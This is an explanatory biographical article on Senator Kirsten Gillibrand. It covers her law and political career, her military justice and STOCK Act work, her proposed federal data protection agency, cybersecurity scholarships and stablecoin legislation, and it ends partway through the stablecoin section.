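# Kirsten Gillibrand: her career and her work on privacy, digital currency and artificial intelligence

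## From corporate law to the Senate

Kirsten Gillibrand is an American lawyer and Democratic politician who has represented New York in the United States Senate since January 2009. As of December 2026, she is the state's junior senator, alongside Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats. She chairs the Democratic Senatorial Campaign Committee (DSCC), the party organization that recruits and funds Senate candidates. She is also the ranking member (the most senior from the minority party) of the Special Committee on Aging and sits on the Armed Services, Appropriations and Intelligence committees.

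Her best-known laws concern the armed forces, guns, and health care for veterans and for people who responded to the attacks of September 11, 2001. She took up technology later, and has proposed a federal agency to protect personal data, worked on the law that regulates stablecoins (digital tokens that their issuers promise to redeem at a fixed value), and written bills on artificial intelligence.

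### Law practice and the tobacco case

Gillibrand comes from Albany, New York. She majored in Asian studies at Dartmouth College and finished law school at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1991. That year she joined Davis Polk & Wardwell, a large Manhattan law firm, as an associate. In 1992 she took leave to clerk for Judge Roger Miner of the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, then went back to the firm.

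Gillibrand's legal work for the cigarette maker Philip Morris drew attention after she entered politics. In the mid-1990s the Justice Department was investigating whether the company's executives had committed perjury by telling Congress they knew of no connection between smoking and cancer. Gillibrand, still a junior associate, became a key member of the defense team. She traveled to the company's laboratory in Germany to interview scientists about its research into that connection. The department eventually dropped the inquiry, and around the same time she became a senior associate.

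Opponents in both of her House campaigns raised the work and the donations from Philip Morris employees, which came to $23,200 for the 2006 race and $18,200 for the 2008 race. Gillibrand answered that she had never hidden the work, that associates had no control over which clients they served, and that she had voted for all three anti-tobacco bills in that session of Congress. Davis Polk did allow associates to withdraw from cases that troubled them morally, which weakens her point about clients. Her votes are a better answer. They don't settle whether she should have taken the work, but they are hard to reconcile with the suspicion that the company had bought her support.

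During the last year of the Clinton administration, she was special counsel to Andrew Cuomo, who was secretary of housing and urban development and later became governor of New York. Part of her job was strengthening enforcement of the Davis–Bacon Act, which sets minimum pay on federal construction projects. In 2001 she became a partner at another law firm, Boies, Schiller & Flexner.

By then she was heavily involved in party politics. She had led the Women's Leadership Forum, a program of the Democratic National Committee, and had worked on Hillary Clinton's 2000 Senate campaign, where she focused on recruiting young women. In 2002 she told Boies Schiller that she wanted to run for office, and the firm let her move to its Albany office. She left in 2005 to run for Congress.

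### A Republican-leaning House seat

New York's 20th congressional district was hard for a Democrat to win. Registered Republicans outnumbered registered Democrats there by more than two to one in 2006, and Republicans had held the area for all but four years since 1913. Gillibrand had considered running in 2004, but Clinton, by then something of a mentor, advised her to wait two years for better conditions.

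She ran well to the right of most of her party, opposing amnesty for illegal immigrants and promising fiscal restraint and protection for gun rights. New York lets candidates combine votes from several parties' ballot lines, and she ran as the candidate of both the Democrats and the left-leaning Working Families Party. The turning point probably came on November 1, when a police report about an emergency call became public. In the call, the wife of the Republican incumbent, John Sweeney, accused him of violence. His campaign called the report false; months later his wife said that he had been physically abusive. Gillibrand won with 53 percent of the vote.

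The 2008 election is stronger evidence of Gillibrand's own appeal than her win over Sweeney, which his troubles and a good national year for Democrats may explain. In 2008 she took 62 percent against Sandy Treadwell, a former New York secretary of state who significantly outspent her, though Barack Obama's presidential campaign helped Democrats across the country that year.

In the House she joined the Blue Dog Coalition, a group of moderate and conservative Democrats, and her record mostly matched that description. She voted against the 2008 bank rescue, objecting to its weak oversight and its earmarks, money that members of Congress direct to particular projects. She voted to withhold federal money from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration enforcement, and for a bill restricting what federal agencies could share with one another about gun buyers. Health care was an exception,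 because she had supported Medicare for All, a single public insurance plan, since her first campaign.

Gillibrand became the first member of Congress to publish her official schedule, including the name of everyone she met on a given day. She also published the earmark requests she received and her personal financial statement. Her office called this the "Sunlight Report", and the *New York Times* praised it in a December 2006 editorial as a "quiet touch of revolution". Other members did not have to do the same, and the public had to rely on her office to keep the list complete. Still, reporters and rivals could compare the people she met with the projects she backed.

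### Appointment and the move left

Clinton resigned her Senate seat in January 2009 to become secretary of state. New York law let Governor David Paterson appoint a replacement to serve until a special election in November 2010. Better-known people wanted the seat, including Cuomo and Caroline Kennedy, daughter of President John F. Kennedy. Gillibrand campaigned for it quietly, stressing that she had won in conservative territory and would complement Schumer, a Brooklyn Democrat. Paterson announced her appointment on January 23. She took office three days later and, at 42, was the youngest senator.

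Upstate newspapers were generally pleased with her appointment because the region had not had a senator of its own since 1971, but many Democrats in and around New York City were unhappy. Carolyn McCarthy, a Long Island congresswoman and gun control advocate, considered a primary challenge over Gillibrand's record on guns, but party leaders backed Gillibrand and pressed serious rivals not to run.

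Her positions then changed quickly. In 2009 she introduced a bill to make gun trafficking a federal crime, after meeting the mother of Nyasia Pryear-Yard, a 17-year-old from Brooklyn killed by a stray bullet. She has since said she was wrong to oppose gun control. She moved even further on immigration. In 2018 she became the first sitting senator to support abolishing Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal deportation agency, and called for a new agency with a different mission.

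Critics read all this as calculation, and the timing lends them some support. The *New York Observer* reported that hours before the appointment, someone in the governor's camp told her to repair her standing with gay rights groups. She contacted one of them and pledged full support for same-sex marriage, which she had previously wanted to leave to the states. Her views changed as she went from representing a conservative district to representing a liberal state. But calculation explains the start of the shift better than her later work on the trafficking bill, which she continued for much longer than surviving a primary required. She reintroduced it in every Congress, saw a similar bipartisan measure get 58 of the 60 votes it needed, and got the core of her bill into law in 2022 as part of a wider gun safety act.

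Gillibrand won the 2010 special election with 63 percent of the vote and a full term in 2012 with 72 percent, then the largest margin of victory for a statewide candidate in New York's history. Her share fell to 67 percent in 2018 and to 59 percent in 2024, her lowest in a Senate race. Her current term runs until January 2031.

### Two laws and how she got them

Gillibrand worked on the STOCK Act of 2012 through a committee she did not sit on. The law states that the ban on insider trading, meaning trading on important information that the public does not have, covers members of Congress and their staff. It also requires members to disclose their trades within 45 days. House Democrats had promoted the idea for years without success. After a television investigation in late 2011 made congressional insider trading a public scandal, Gillibrand and Scott Brown, a Republican from Massachusetts,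 each introduced a Senate bill. Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, merged the two, and President Obama signed the result in April 2012.

Disclosure rules still allowed members of Congress to own shares in companies whose business came before Congress, provided they filed their disclosures on time. In July 2023 Gillibrand and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed to ban stock ownership for members of Congress, senior executive branch officials, and their spouses and dependents.

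Her campaign on military justice took far longer and met resistance inside her own party. Under the old system, commanders decided whether sexual assault cases in the armed forces went to trial. They usually had no legal training and might know both the accused and the accuser. In 2013 Gillibrand proposed giving that decision to independent military prosecutors. She argued that victims did not report crimes because they did not trust the chain of command to treat them fairly.

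Military leaders replied that commanders could not keep discipline without this power. Claire McCaskill, a Democratic senator and former prosecutor, added that commanders had sent some cases to trial that prosecutors had turned down, so the change might lead to fewer trials. The dispute was partly about facts. If victims were staying silent because they feared the chain of command, counting the cases that commanders pursued would miss most of the problem.

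Carl Levin, the Democrat who chaired the Armed Services Committee, kept her proposal out of the committee's defense bill in 2013. In March 2014 she brought it to the Senate floor, where it won 55 votes, five short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, the extended debate a minority can use to block a bill. She kept reintroducing it, and by 2021 more than 60 senators supported it. By then, a review commission appointed by the Pentagon had also recommended taking sexual assault prosecutions away from commanders.

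Even then, negotiators from the two chambers cut her version back. The defense act that became law in December 2021 created independent prosecutors, called special trial counsel, but left commanders with some powers over the trials. Gillibrand objected that this fell short of real independence. A year later she secured provisions in the next defense act that completed the transfer of authority to prosecute sexual assault and certain other serious crimes.

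Both of those acts were versions of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets policy for the military. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, so it is unusually useful to a senator whose bill might never get floor time alone. The House and Senate Armed Services committees write the first drafts, to which their members can add provisions, and other senators can propose amendments on the floor. Negotiators then agree on a single text, and each chamber votes on the whole text.

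Provisions in the annual defense act can have little to do with the military. The act for fiscal year 2015 included a measure from Gillibrand, Schumer and Representative Hakeem Jeffries that ordered a study of whether a monument in a Brooklyn park should join the national park system. The drawback is that the final negotiations happen largely in private, and negotiators can narrow or drop a provision that has broad support, as Gillibrand found in 2021.

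### The 2020 presidential campaign

In a 2018 debate Gillibrand promised to serve out her full Senate term if she won. In January 2019 she formed an exploratory committee for a presidential run, and she declared her candidacy on March 17.

Her platform focused largely on families and money in politics. Her "Family Bill of Rights" combined paid leave, universal prekindergarten and help with child care costs. Another plan would have given each voter up to $600 in public money to donate to federal candidates. She also supported Medicare for All and a price on carbon emissions. Technology was much less prominent among her main plans, and she introduced her data protection bill in 2020, after leaving the race.

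Gillibrand ended her campaign on August 28, 2019. Candidates needed 130,000 individual donors and at least 2 percent support in four approved polls to enter the third televised debate, and she had met neither condition.

Many commentators blamed the failure of Gillibrand's presidential campaign on her treatment of Al Franken, a popular Democratic senator from Minnesota. In December 2017, after several women had accused Franken of sexual misconduct, she became the first Democratic senator to call for his resignation, without waiting for the Senate Ethics Committee to review the allegations. More than two dozen Democratic senators followed her, and he soon resigned. Some of the senators later regretted doing so, but Gillibrand did not. Some wealthy donors and fundraisers cited her role in his resignation when they refused to support her in 2019.

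Their refusal surely cost her money, but it is less convincing as a full explanation, because the debate rules counted donors regardless of how much each gave. Other accounts point to her message. She presented herself as the feminist candidate in a field with several prominent women, and voters had trouble seeing what set her apart. That fits her weak polling better, though the two explanations overlap, because a campaign short of large donations has less to spend on advertising to find small donors. She also damaged her own standing as a feminist candidate around the time she launched her campaign. A former aide criticized her for keeping a male staff member whom the aide had accused of sexual harassment, and her office dismissed him only after inquiries by *Politico* turned up new evidence.

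### Committees and their reach

A senator can introduce a bill on any subject, but the Senate normally sends it to the committee responsible for that subject, whose chair largely decides whether it goes further. Gillibrand's committee assignments therefore explain much about which of her technology ideas had a direct route into law.

| Committee | Her time on it | What it lets her do on technology |
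|---|---|---|
| Armed Services | Since 2011 | Write rules for military AI, cyber forces and weapons into the NDAA |
| Select Committee on Intelligence | Since 2021 | Oversee surveillance and cyber operations by the intelligence agencies, often in secret |
| Appropriations | Since 2025 | Set agency budgets and attach conditions to them |
| Special Committee on Aging | Ranking member since 2025 | Investigate fraud against older people, including scams that use AI |
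| Agriculture, Nutrition and Forestry | 2009–2025 | Oversee the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which polices derivatives and some digital asset trading |
| Environment and Public Works | 2009–2021 | Little directly |
| Foreign Relations | 2009–2011 | Little directly |

Gillibrand's most important committee has been Armed Services. She chaired its Personnel Subcommittee from 2013 to 2015 and again from 2021 to 2023, and was its ranking member in between. It handles military justice, which let her hold hearings during the long fight over sexual assault cases. From 2023 to 2025 she chaired the Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities, whose work includes military research and new technology.

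She sits on the Appropriations subcommittee that funds the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal laboratory that writes technical standards, including guidance on AI. She is also the ranking member of the Appropriations subcommittee for transportation and housing. The Aging committee can hold hearings and publish findings, but it cannot send legislation to the Senate floor.

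Consumer privacy bills normally go to the Commerce Committee, which oversees the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the regulator that handles most privacy cases against companies. Bills on banks and payments go to the Banking Committee. Gillibrand sits on neither committee, so to pass such a bill she needs an ally on the relevant committee, as she had in Lieberman for the STOCK Act, or a larger bill to attach it to. Her years on the Agriculture Committee gave her some standing in debates over digital assets, but she had no vote when the Banking Committee took them up.

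### The 2026 majority

Gillibrand asked to chair the DSCC after the 2024 election, in which the Democrats lost the Senate. Political Wire's *The Unlikely Resurgence of Kirsten Gillibrand* (2026) quotes a Washington Sun report that even the most optimistic Democrats saw no path back to power in a single election cycle. She became chair in January 2025, when the party held 47 seats.

On the night of November 3, 2026, CBS News projected that Democrats had won the Senate (*Democrats win majority in the Senate, flipping control of upper chamber*, 2026). A week later, Celock (2026) reported in *Kirsten Gillibrand's leadership lessons* that at least seven seats had changed hands and that Gillibrand wanted to stay in the leadership. The final split is 56 to 44, and the new majority takes over in January 2027.

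It is hard to say how much of this was her doing. Gould (2026), a former congressional aide who has known and admired Gillibrand since 2008, argues in *Gillibrand Deserves Another Term At The DSCC* that she volunteered for a job nobody else wanted when the outlook was bleak. Higgins (2026) argues the opposite from the left in *It's Time to Ditch Kirsten Gillibrand*, calling her the wrong person to lead the committee into 2028.

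National conditions clearly helped the Democrats. *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team* (Stanton, 2026) cites a late November poll in which 60 percent of Americans disapproved of President Donald Trump. But Schumer's rating in the same poll was lower than Trump's, so the Democrats won a large majority without a popular leader in the Senate. Candidate selection and spending may therefore have mattered more than usual.

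Gillibrand is already looking ahead to the 2028 Senate elections. Political Wire's *Gillibrand Is Dreaming of a Democratic Supermajority* (2026) quotes a *Politico* interview in which she described seven more seats that Democrats might gain that year. Sixty seats would let them end filibusters without Republican votes. With 56, they still need at least four Republicans for most bills, including hers.

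It was not public by December 6 whether she will run that campaign. On December 1 the party's senators chose Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen of Maryland by 38 votes to 12, and Gillibrand was among those who said openly that they had voted for Schumer, Stanton reports. The Senate Democratic Caucus' *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress* (2026), released two days later, lists neither Gillibrand nor a DSCC chair, so her absence alone is weak evidence about her prospects.

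No announcement of her committee posts for 2027 had appeared either. The law firm Jenner & Block's *Democrats Flip the Senate* says that the majority party chooses committee chairs through a mix of seniority, party rules and internal votes, and that seniority has historically mattered most. On that basis, she would be a natural choice to chair the Aging committee, where she is the senior Democrat.

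On December 6, Schumer, aged 76, announced that he will not seek reelection in 2028 and will spend his last two years in office as majority leader, according to *Chuck Schumer to Retire in 2028 After Nearly Five Decades in Congress* (Fox, 2026). Gillibrand is set to become New York's senior senator when he leaves in January 2029, with two years left in her own term.

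## A federal agency for personal data

Much of New York's technology industry opposed Gillibrand's first prominent position on internet law. She and Schumer cosponsored the PROTECT IP Act of 2011, a bill aimed at foreign websites that sold counterfeit goods or pirated films and music. It would have let the Justice Department seek court orders requiring American internet providers, search engines, payment companies and advertising networks to stop dealing with such sites. Opponents feared that the orders would block lawful speech and make the internet's address system less secure. On January 18, 2012, while Wikipedia and many other sites went offline in protest, New York technology workers demonstrated outside the two senators' Manhattan offices. Senate leaders postponed the vote two days later and never revived the bill.

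That dispute was about copyright. Gillibrand's record on privacy before 2020 is thin. In March 2017 she voted against repealing rules that would have required internet providers to get permission before sharing customers' browsing histories, but every other Senate Democrat did too, so her vote is weak evidence of a particular interest in privacy. She introduced her main privacy proposal, the Data Protection Act, in February 2020.

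### An enforcer without a code

A data protection agency is a public body that mainly enforces rules on the collection and use of personal data. Britain, France and Ireland each have one. The United States relies mostly on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also polices false advertising, reviews mergers and sues monopolies. The FTC's general power over privacy comes from a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Under this ban, the FTC can, for example, act against a company that breaks its own privacy policy, but it usually cannot fine a company for a first violation. Narrower laws cover particular kinds of data, such as credit reports and information about children.

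Gillibrand's first bill was mainly about creating an agency to enforce privacy rules, while other Senate proposals created specific rights and duties, as Cosgrove notes in *A run down of US Sen. Gillibrand's proposed Data Protection Act*. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's privacy law give people rights to see the data a company holds about them and, in many cases, have it deleted. Kemp (2020) scored senators' privacy bills against these two laws in *Federal Privacy Law Bingo*, but found no basis for scoring Gillibrand's.

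Two House Democrats from California, Anna Eshoo and Zoe Lofgren, had already proposed the Online Privacy Act, which paired a new agency with a general privacy law. Inside Privacy's *Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand Proposes New Digital Privacy Agency* contrasts their bill with Gillibrand's narrower plan.

### Her argument

Gillibrand's argument starts with consent. Companies took some personal data without permission, according to her office's *Confronting A Data Privacy Crisis, Gillibrand Announces Landmark Legislation* (2020), and in many other cases consumers "had little idea what they were signing up for". The examples that follow are mostly security failures, including the 2017 theft of data from the credit bureau Equifax. They don't support the point about consent very well, because hackers can also steal data from people who understood and agreed to a company's terms. Equifax is the better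 example, since credit bureaus hold files on people who never chose to deal with them.

Gillibrand also argues that existing regulators are not up to the job. Newsday's *Gillibrand seeks creation of agency to protect Americans' online privacy* reports that she told a news conference that month that the FTC had neither the expertise nor the political will. Her office accused the commission of failing to enforce its own orders and of ignoring dozens of detailed complaints. The FTC was small for the task. In 2019 it told Congress that it had about 40 full-time staff working on privacy and data security, while Britain's data protection office had about 500 employees in all. But a staff shortage is a different problem from a lack of will, and Congress could fix the shortage without creating a new agency.

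Gillibrand also compares the United States with other countries. In 2020 and 2021 she called it the only member of the Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, without a federal data protection agency. By 2024 she had changed this to "virtually the only" member. The later wording is safer because Chile, a member since 2010, did not pass a law creating a dedicated authority until 2024. The comparison still supports her case, but most of the foreign agencies enforce a general privacy law, so it is better evidence for having both an agency and such a law than for having an agency alone.

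Gillibrand concludes from all this that the country needs a new regulator. Her *Sen. Gillibrand: Pass The Data Protection Act* (2021), written for the progressive polling group Data for Progress, compares it with the Food and Drug Administration, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress set up after the 2008 financial crisis. In each case, she argues, the economy had changed in ways that people could not protect themselves against. She also cites the group's finding that nearly 8 in 10 Americans supported a data protection agency. Support may fall, though, once people consider the agency's fees and its effect on the services they use.

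### How the agency would work

The *Data Protection Act of 2021*, the more developed of her two versions, would put a single director in charge of the agency for a five-year term. The president would choose the director, subject to Senate confirmation, from people with expertise in technology, data protection, civil rights, law and social science.

The agency would have to seek public comment and then write rules on risky uses of data, unfair or discriminatory practices, and companies' duties to limit and secure the data they collect. It would take complaints through a toll-free number and a website and publish them in a searchable database with personal details removed.

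The agency could examine large companies routinely, without first suspecting a violation. If it had reason to believe that someone held information about a violation, it could demand documents, written answers or testimony. It could also subpoena witnesses and records for its hearings, and a federal court could punish anyone who defied an order to comply. The 2020 press release had promised the power to demand documents before a case begins, but the *Data Protection Act of 2020* contained only the subpoenas, and the 2021 text added the missing power.

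If the agency found a violation, it could hold a hearing and order the company to stop, or it could sue. Remedies could include refunds, damages and the surrender of data or algorithms obtained through the violation. Penalties would go into a fund for victims. State attorneys general could also enforce the act, but it gives individuals no right to sue.

| | February 2020 | June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
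| Who is covered | Anyone handling personal data, except for personal or household purposes | Anyone handling more than a minimal amount, except individuals with purely noncommercial reasons |
| Companies open to routine examination | Those with revenue above $25 million, or data on 50,000 people, households or devices a year, or at least half their revenue from selling data | Those that meet either of the first two tests |
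| New high-risk data practices | Public rulemaking and agency approval before use | Risk assessments before use and evaluations afterward, with no general approval requirement |
| Civil rights office | None | Required, with annual reports to Congress |
| Mergers | No role | Reports on privacy effects to the FTC and the Justice Department |
| President's power to remove the director | Only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance | At will |
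| Maximum penalty per day | $5,000, rising to $25,000 for reckless and $1 million for knowing violations | The same, tripled when the data belongs to children under 13 |
| Funding | Money from Congress | Fees on large companies, with money from Congress also allowed |

The biggest change in the 2021 version is the loss of prior approval. The agency's functions in the 2020 text included holding a formal rulemaking before anyone could use a new high-risk data practice, which would have been close to unworkable with hundreds of companies launching new profiling tools every year. The new version relies on assessments and inspections instead, so companies could move faster, but the agency would catch some harms only after they had happened.

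Her office's *Gillibrand Introduces New And Improved Consumer Watchdog Agency* (2021) describes the agency's merger power as authority to review "Big Tech mergers". The agency would report on mergers to the regulators who can block them, but could not block them itself. It would have to report on any merger involving a company above either size threshold, which would include many companies that are not large technology firms. For example, a website that logs about 140 new devices a day would pass the 50,000-device threshold in a year.

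The director lost job protection because the Supreme Court struck down a similar protection for the head of the CFPB in *Seila Law v. CFPB* in June 2020. The *Data Protection Act of 2021 (Gillibrand) Section-by-Section*, from Gillibrand's office, cites that case as the reason. The change weakens the agency's claim to independence. Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who cosponsored the 2021 bill, wanted an agency "like the CFPB". In February 2025 the CFPB's acting director, a Trump appointee, ordered its staff to stop almost all work. A president hostile to privacy regulation could do the same to a data protection agency, even if company fees kept it funded.

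### A hiring algorithm under the 2021 bill

Suppose a company sells software that scores job applicants from their résumés, recorded interviews and public social media posts. It has revenue of $12 million and handles 400,000 applicants a year. Employers see the scores and make the final decisions.

Both the company and its customers would be "data aggregators", the bill's term for those that handle more than a minimal amount of personal data. Because the company works on employers' behalf, it may also count as a "service provider", which is subject to the same prohibitions. Its revenue is below the $25 million threshold, but it handles data on far more than 50,000 people, so the agency could examine it and charge it fees.

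The scoring is a high-risk data practice on several grounds. The bill's list of such practices includes any use of an automated decision system, which it defines as a computational process that makes a decision or helps a person make one. The software would therefore be covered even if a recruiter made the final decision. The list also includes profiling people on a large scale, combining data from several sources, and scoring people's eligibility for jobs. The item on biometric data covers only identifying people, so it would not apply if the software analyzed faces only to judge applicants' manner.

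The agency could then require a risk assessment before launch. The assessment would describe the software's design, purpose and training data, weigh its costs and benefits, and explain how the company would reduce bias. After launch, the agency could require an evaluation of the software's accuracy and any unequal effects on groups such as women or disabled people. The evaluation might show that the software marked down applicants with gaps in employment, and so rejected more women who had taken time off to care for children. The agency could treat this as discrimination, order the company to stop and seek to take away the algorithm. For a violation lasting 100 days, the maximum penalty would ordinarily be $500,000, or $2.5 million if the company had been reckless and $100 million if it had acted knowingly.

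Employment law already forbids much of this discrimination, but rejected applicants seldom know how software scored them and can't easily compare their scores with other people's. Routine examinations are probably the bill's best feature, because finding discrimination would not depend on a victim noticing it.

Taken literally, the same definition also covers much less worrying software, such as a spam filter, which makes decisions by computation. Kagan, in *US Data Protection Act Would Create a Federal Data Privacy Oversight Agency*, calls the definition "very broad". The agency could reduce this problem in practice by limiting a rule to certain kinds of companies, but businesses would have to wait for those rules to know what the law required of them.

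### Support and objections

Privacy, consumer and civil rights groups backed both versions. The most prominent was the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group that had long campaigned for such an agency. EPIC's *Sen. Gillibrand Introduces U.S. Data Protection Agency Bill* (2021) says the FTC lacks basic competence on privacy. EPIC's *The U.S. Urgently Needs a Data Protection Agency* blames the FTC's inaction for the spread of tracking from browser cookies to surveillance across all of a person's devices. Public Citizen, Color of Change and the Consumer Federation of America also endorsed the 2020 bill.

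The main alternative is to strengthen the FTC. It already has investigators, economists and decades of cases, and Congress could give it more staff, simpler rulemaking and the power to fine first offenders. Most privacy legislation has taken this approach. Axios' *Gillibrand proposes new Data Protection Agency* notes that in 2020 neither the bipartisan House draft nor the rival bills from the Senate Commerce Committee's leaders included a new agency. Supporters of Gillibrand's plan answer that privacy will always compete with the FTC's other work, and that the commission was timid under both parties. Their account of the past is fair, but weak powers and small budgets may have caused much of that timidity. Strengthening the FTC would also be quicker, so the case for a new agency depends on whether having one devoted to privacy is worth the years it would take to build.

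Others object that an agency would be of little use without a full code of rights. The 2021 bill partly addresses this by requiring the agency to write rules that let people see, correct and delete their data and limit its use. The law firm BCLP's *Comparison of the CCPA and CPRA* finds these rights similar to those in California law. But rights created by an agency are easier to undo than rights written into a statute, especially when the president can replace the director at any time. Courts have also grown more skeptical of agencies that make major policy under broad mandates.

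Cost and overlap are also problems. The bill sets no budget and no cap on fees. The new agency would take over the FTC's power to write rules under existing privacy laws, such as the one protecting children online, while the FTC would keep its general power to sue over unfair and deceptive practices. Two federal regulators could therefore pursue one company for the same conduct. The bill directs the agency to coordinate with the FTC and a long list of other bodies, but it has no firm rule for which one leads. It also doesn't require the agency to weigh a rule's costs against its benefits. The 2020 version did, and her office's summary of the 2021 bill still describes that requirement, although it had been dropped from the bill itself.

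Both versions of Gillibrand's bill leave stronger state privacy protections in place, so people in states with strict laws would not lose rights. This pleases consumer groups and states such as California. Many businesses now face general privacy laws in about 20 states and want one national standard instead, so they have little reason to support her bill.

The bill has also drawn criticism from the left. The Chisholm Legacy Project's *U.S. Data Protection Act of 2021* notes that the bill offers no remedy for harm that data practices have already done to Black communities. The bill's victims' fund would pay out only from penalties the agency collects.

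### What became of it

The Senate sent both bills to the Commerce Committee, on which Gillibrand has no seat. She introduced the first without a cosponsor, although she was looking for some in both parties. Brown cosponsored the second in 2021, but he chaired the Banking Committee at the time and so could not move the bill through Commerce either. Neither bill reached a floor vote. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Act of 2021* records that the second lapsed when that Congress ended on January 3, 2023.

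She returned to the idea in February 2024, this time linking it to artificial intelligence. Her article in The Hill, *It's open season on personal data*, opens with a New York mother who heard what sounded like her 14-year-old daughter crying that she had been arrested. A supposed police officer then demanded $15,500 in bail. The voice was an AI clone, possibly made from clips on social media. Gillibrand argued that a data protection agency could fight such scams by setting and enforcing rules on data.

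The example is vivid, but the bill isn't well suited to preventing that kind of scam. Cloning a voice to steal money is already fraud, and criminals will ignore a requirement to file risk assessments. If the clips came from a family's public posts, stricter rules for companies might not have kept the caller from getting them. The agency could do more about the leaked phone numbers, addresses and family details that help scammers choose victims and sound convincing. Gillibrand has since pursued AI scams more directly.

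Gillibrand does not appear to have reintroduced the bill since 2021, and the article has no mention of a new version. She has been more persistent on gun trafficking and military justice.

As of December 2026, the United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. The closest attempt was the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which a House committee approved by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022. The bill would have created a privacy bureau inside the FTC, but it never reached the House floor, partly because California's leaders objected that it would override their state's law. A successor bill failed in June 2024, when the same committee canceled a planned vote. House Republicans began work on another approach in 2025.

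Congress has passed narrower measures, including a 2024 ban on data brokers selling sensitive data to foreign adversaries and a 2025 law that makes platforms remove intimate images posted without consent. It put the FTC in charge of enforcing both. Democrats will control the Commerce Committee from January 2027, but that may not help Gillibrand's agency much, because Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, has built her own privacy bills around a stronger FTC.

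## Cyber training and stablecoins: the measures that became law

Gillibrand had more success with a cybersecurity scholarship and a law on stablecoins than with the Data Protection Act. She used her seat on the Armed Services Committee to get the scholarship into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The stablecoin law took longer because those bills went to the Banking Committee, where she depended on Republican partners.

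### Cybercrime and the National Guard

Gillibrand took up cybersecurity within months of reaching the Senate. Her first bill on the subject, in July 2009, was modest. FCW's *Cybersecurity* (2009) describes it as encouraging the secretary of state to work with other governments on cybersecurity and requiring a report to Congress.

In March 2010 she and Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican, proposed a stronger bill. According to LegiScan's *International Cybercrime Reporting and Cooperation Act*, it would have required the president to report every year on cybercrime based in each country and on how well that country's laws and police dealt with it. It died without a vote, and they tried again in August 2011. The second version encouraged but did not require the president to withdraw aid from uncooperative countries, according to Nextgov's *Hatch, Gillibrand introduce international cybercrime bill*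 (2011). Governments that sheltered criminals could reasonably have doubted the threat. Gillibrand's office later announced that a comprehensive cybersecurity bill included similar measures, but that bill twice fell short of 60 votes in 2012.

Gillibrand's next proposal, the *Cyber Warrior Act of 2013*, called for a National Guard team in each state to respond to attacks on computer networks. The Guard is a part-time force that normally answers to state governors, and many of its members have technical civilian jobs. According to LegiScan, Guard members could also have trained local police and, on a governor's order, helped a state respond to an emergency.

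The bill did not pass on its own, and its influence is hard to determine. Gillibrand's office credits it with prompting a requirement in the NDAA for fiscal year 2014. According to an announcement on the news site Dark Reading, it instead led to language in the following year's act that only urged the Pentagon to consider the role of reserve forces. The Army later planned ten Guard teams, each shared by several states, and New York and New Jersey jointly won one. This was far fewer than one team per state, and the Army was expanding its cyber forces regardless of the bill.

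### The Cyber Service Academy

The Cyber Service Academy is a scholarship program, despite its name. Gillibrand and Representative Mike Rogers, an Alabama Republican, had wanted a government-funded civilian university for cybersecurity and technology, modeled on the military academies. Government Executive's *Gillibrand Ditches Military-Services Style Cyber Academy Idea for DOD Scholarship Program* (2022) reports that the NDAA for fiscal year 2023 replaced the proposed university with scholarships at existing colleges. This was probably the better plan, since the government did not have to build a campus or hire a faculty before training anyone.

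The scholarship covers full tuition, some books and fees, a laptop and a stipend, according to Gillibrand's office. After graduating, recipients take a cyber job in the Defense Department or an intelligence agency. SUNY Canton, a public college in northern New York, told its students that they would owe a year of service for each year of funding, and that funding could start in the third year of a bachelor's degree or the second year of an associate's degree.

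Congress expanded the program in the NDAA for fiscal year 2024, and her office listed a further expansion in the bill for fiscal year 2026. Her office also says that she "created" the program, which slightly overstates her role, since she made an existing benefit larger and better known. The Defense Department already had a Cyber Scholarship Program that paid for tuition, books and lab fees in return for service, and her office directed students to it on its *Cyber Service Academy* page while the new program was being set up. The department now uses the Cyber Service Academy name for its scholarships.

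Her office does not appear to have published how many students have taken part, which makes the program hard to judge. SUNY Canton said the department had nearly 30,000 unfilled cyber positions. Even several hundred graduates a year would fill only a small share of those, and the government would still have to persuade them to stay after their required service.

### What a stablecoin is

Payment stablecoins are digital tokens meant for payments, with a fixed value that is usually one dollar. People use them to trade other digital assets, send money abroad and, less often, buy things. The tokens move on a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that many computers maintain, so a payment can go through at any hour without passing from bank to bank.

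| | Bitcoin | Payment stablecoin | Bank deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the holder money | Nobody | The issuer | The bank |
| Value in dollars | Whatever buyers will pay | Fixed, if the issuer can redeem | Fixed |
| Assets behind it | None | Cash and short-term, low-risk assets, dollar for dollar | Mostly loans and securities |
| Federal insurance | None | None | Usually up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank |
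| Interest | None | The issuer may not pay it | The bank may pay it |

Bitcoin's price roughly doubled from about $60,000 in the year after the 2024 election and then fell most of the way back. A stablecoin's price should stay steady. The danger with a stablecoin is that the issuer won't have the money when holders ask for it.

### From a broad bill to a narrow one

Gillibrand worked on digital assets with Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican who sits on the Banking Committee. In June 2022 they introduced the Responsible Financial Innovation Act, which was meant to cover almost the whole industry. It would have given the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) authority over much of the trading in digital assets, exempted small purchases from capital gains tax and required stablecoin issuers to hold full reserves. Gillibrand was then on the Agriculture Committee, which oversees the CFTC,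 so between them the senators sat on both of the committees most important to the bill.

That November the crypto exchange FTX collapsed after using its customers' money, and many Democrats lost interest in legislation that might make the industry look respectable. Schwartz (2023) described Gillibrand in *Fortune* as one of the few Democrats in Congress still calling for new rules. She and Lummis released a revised bill in July 2023, but it also stalled.

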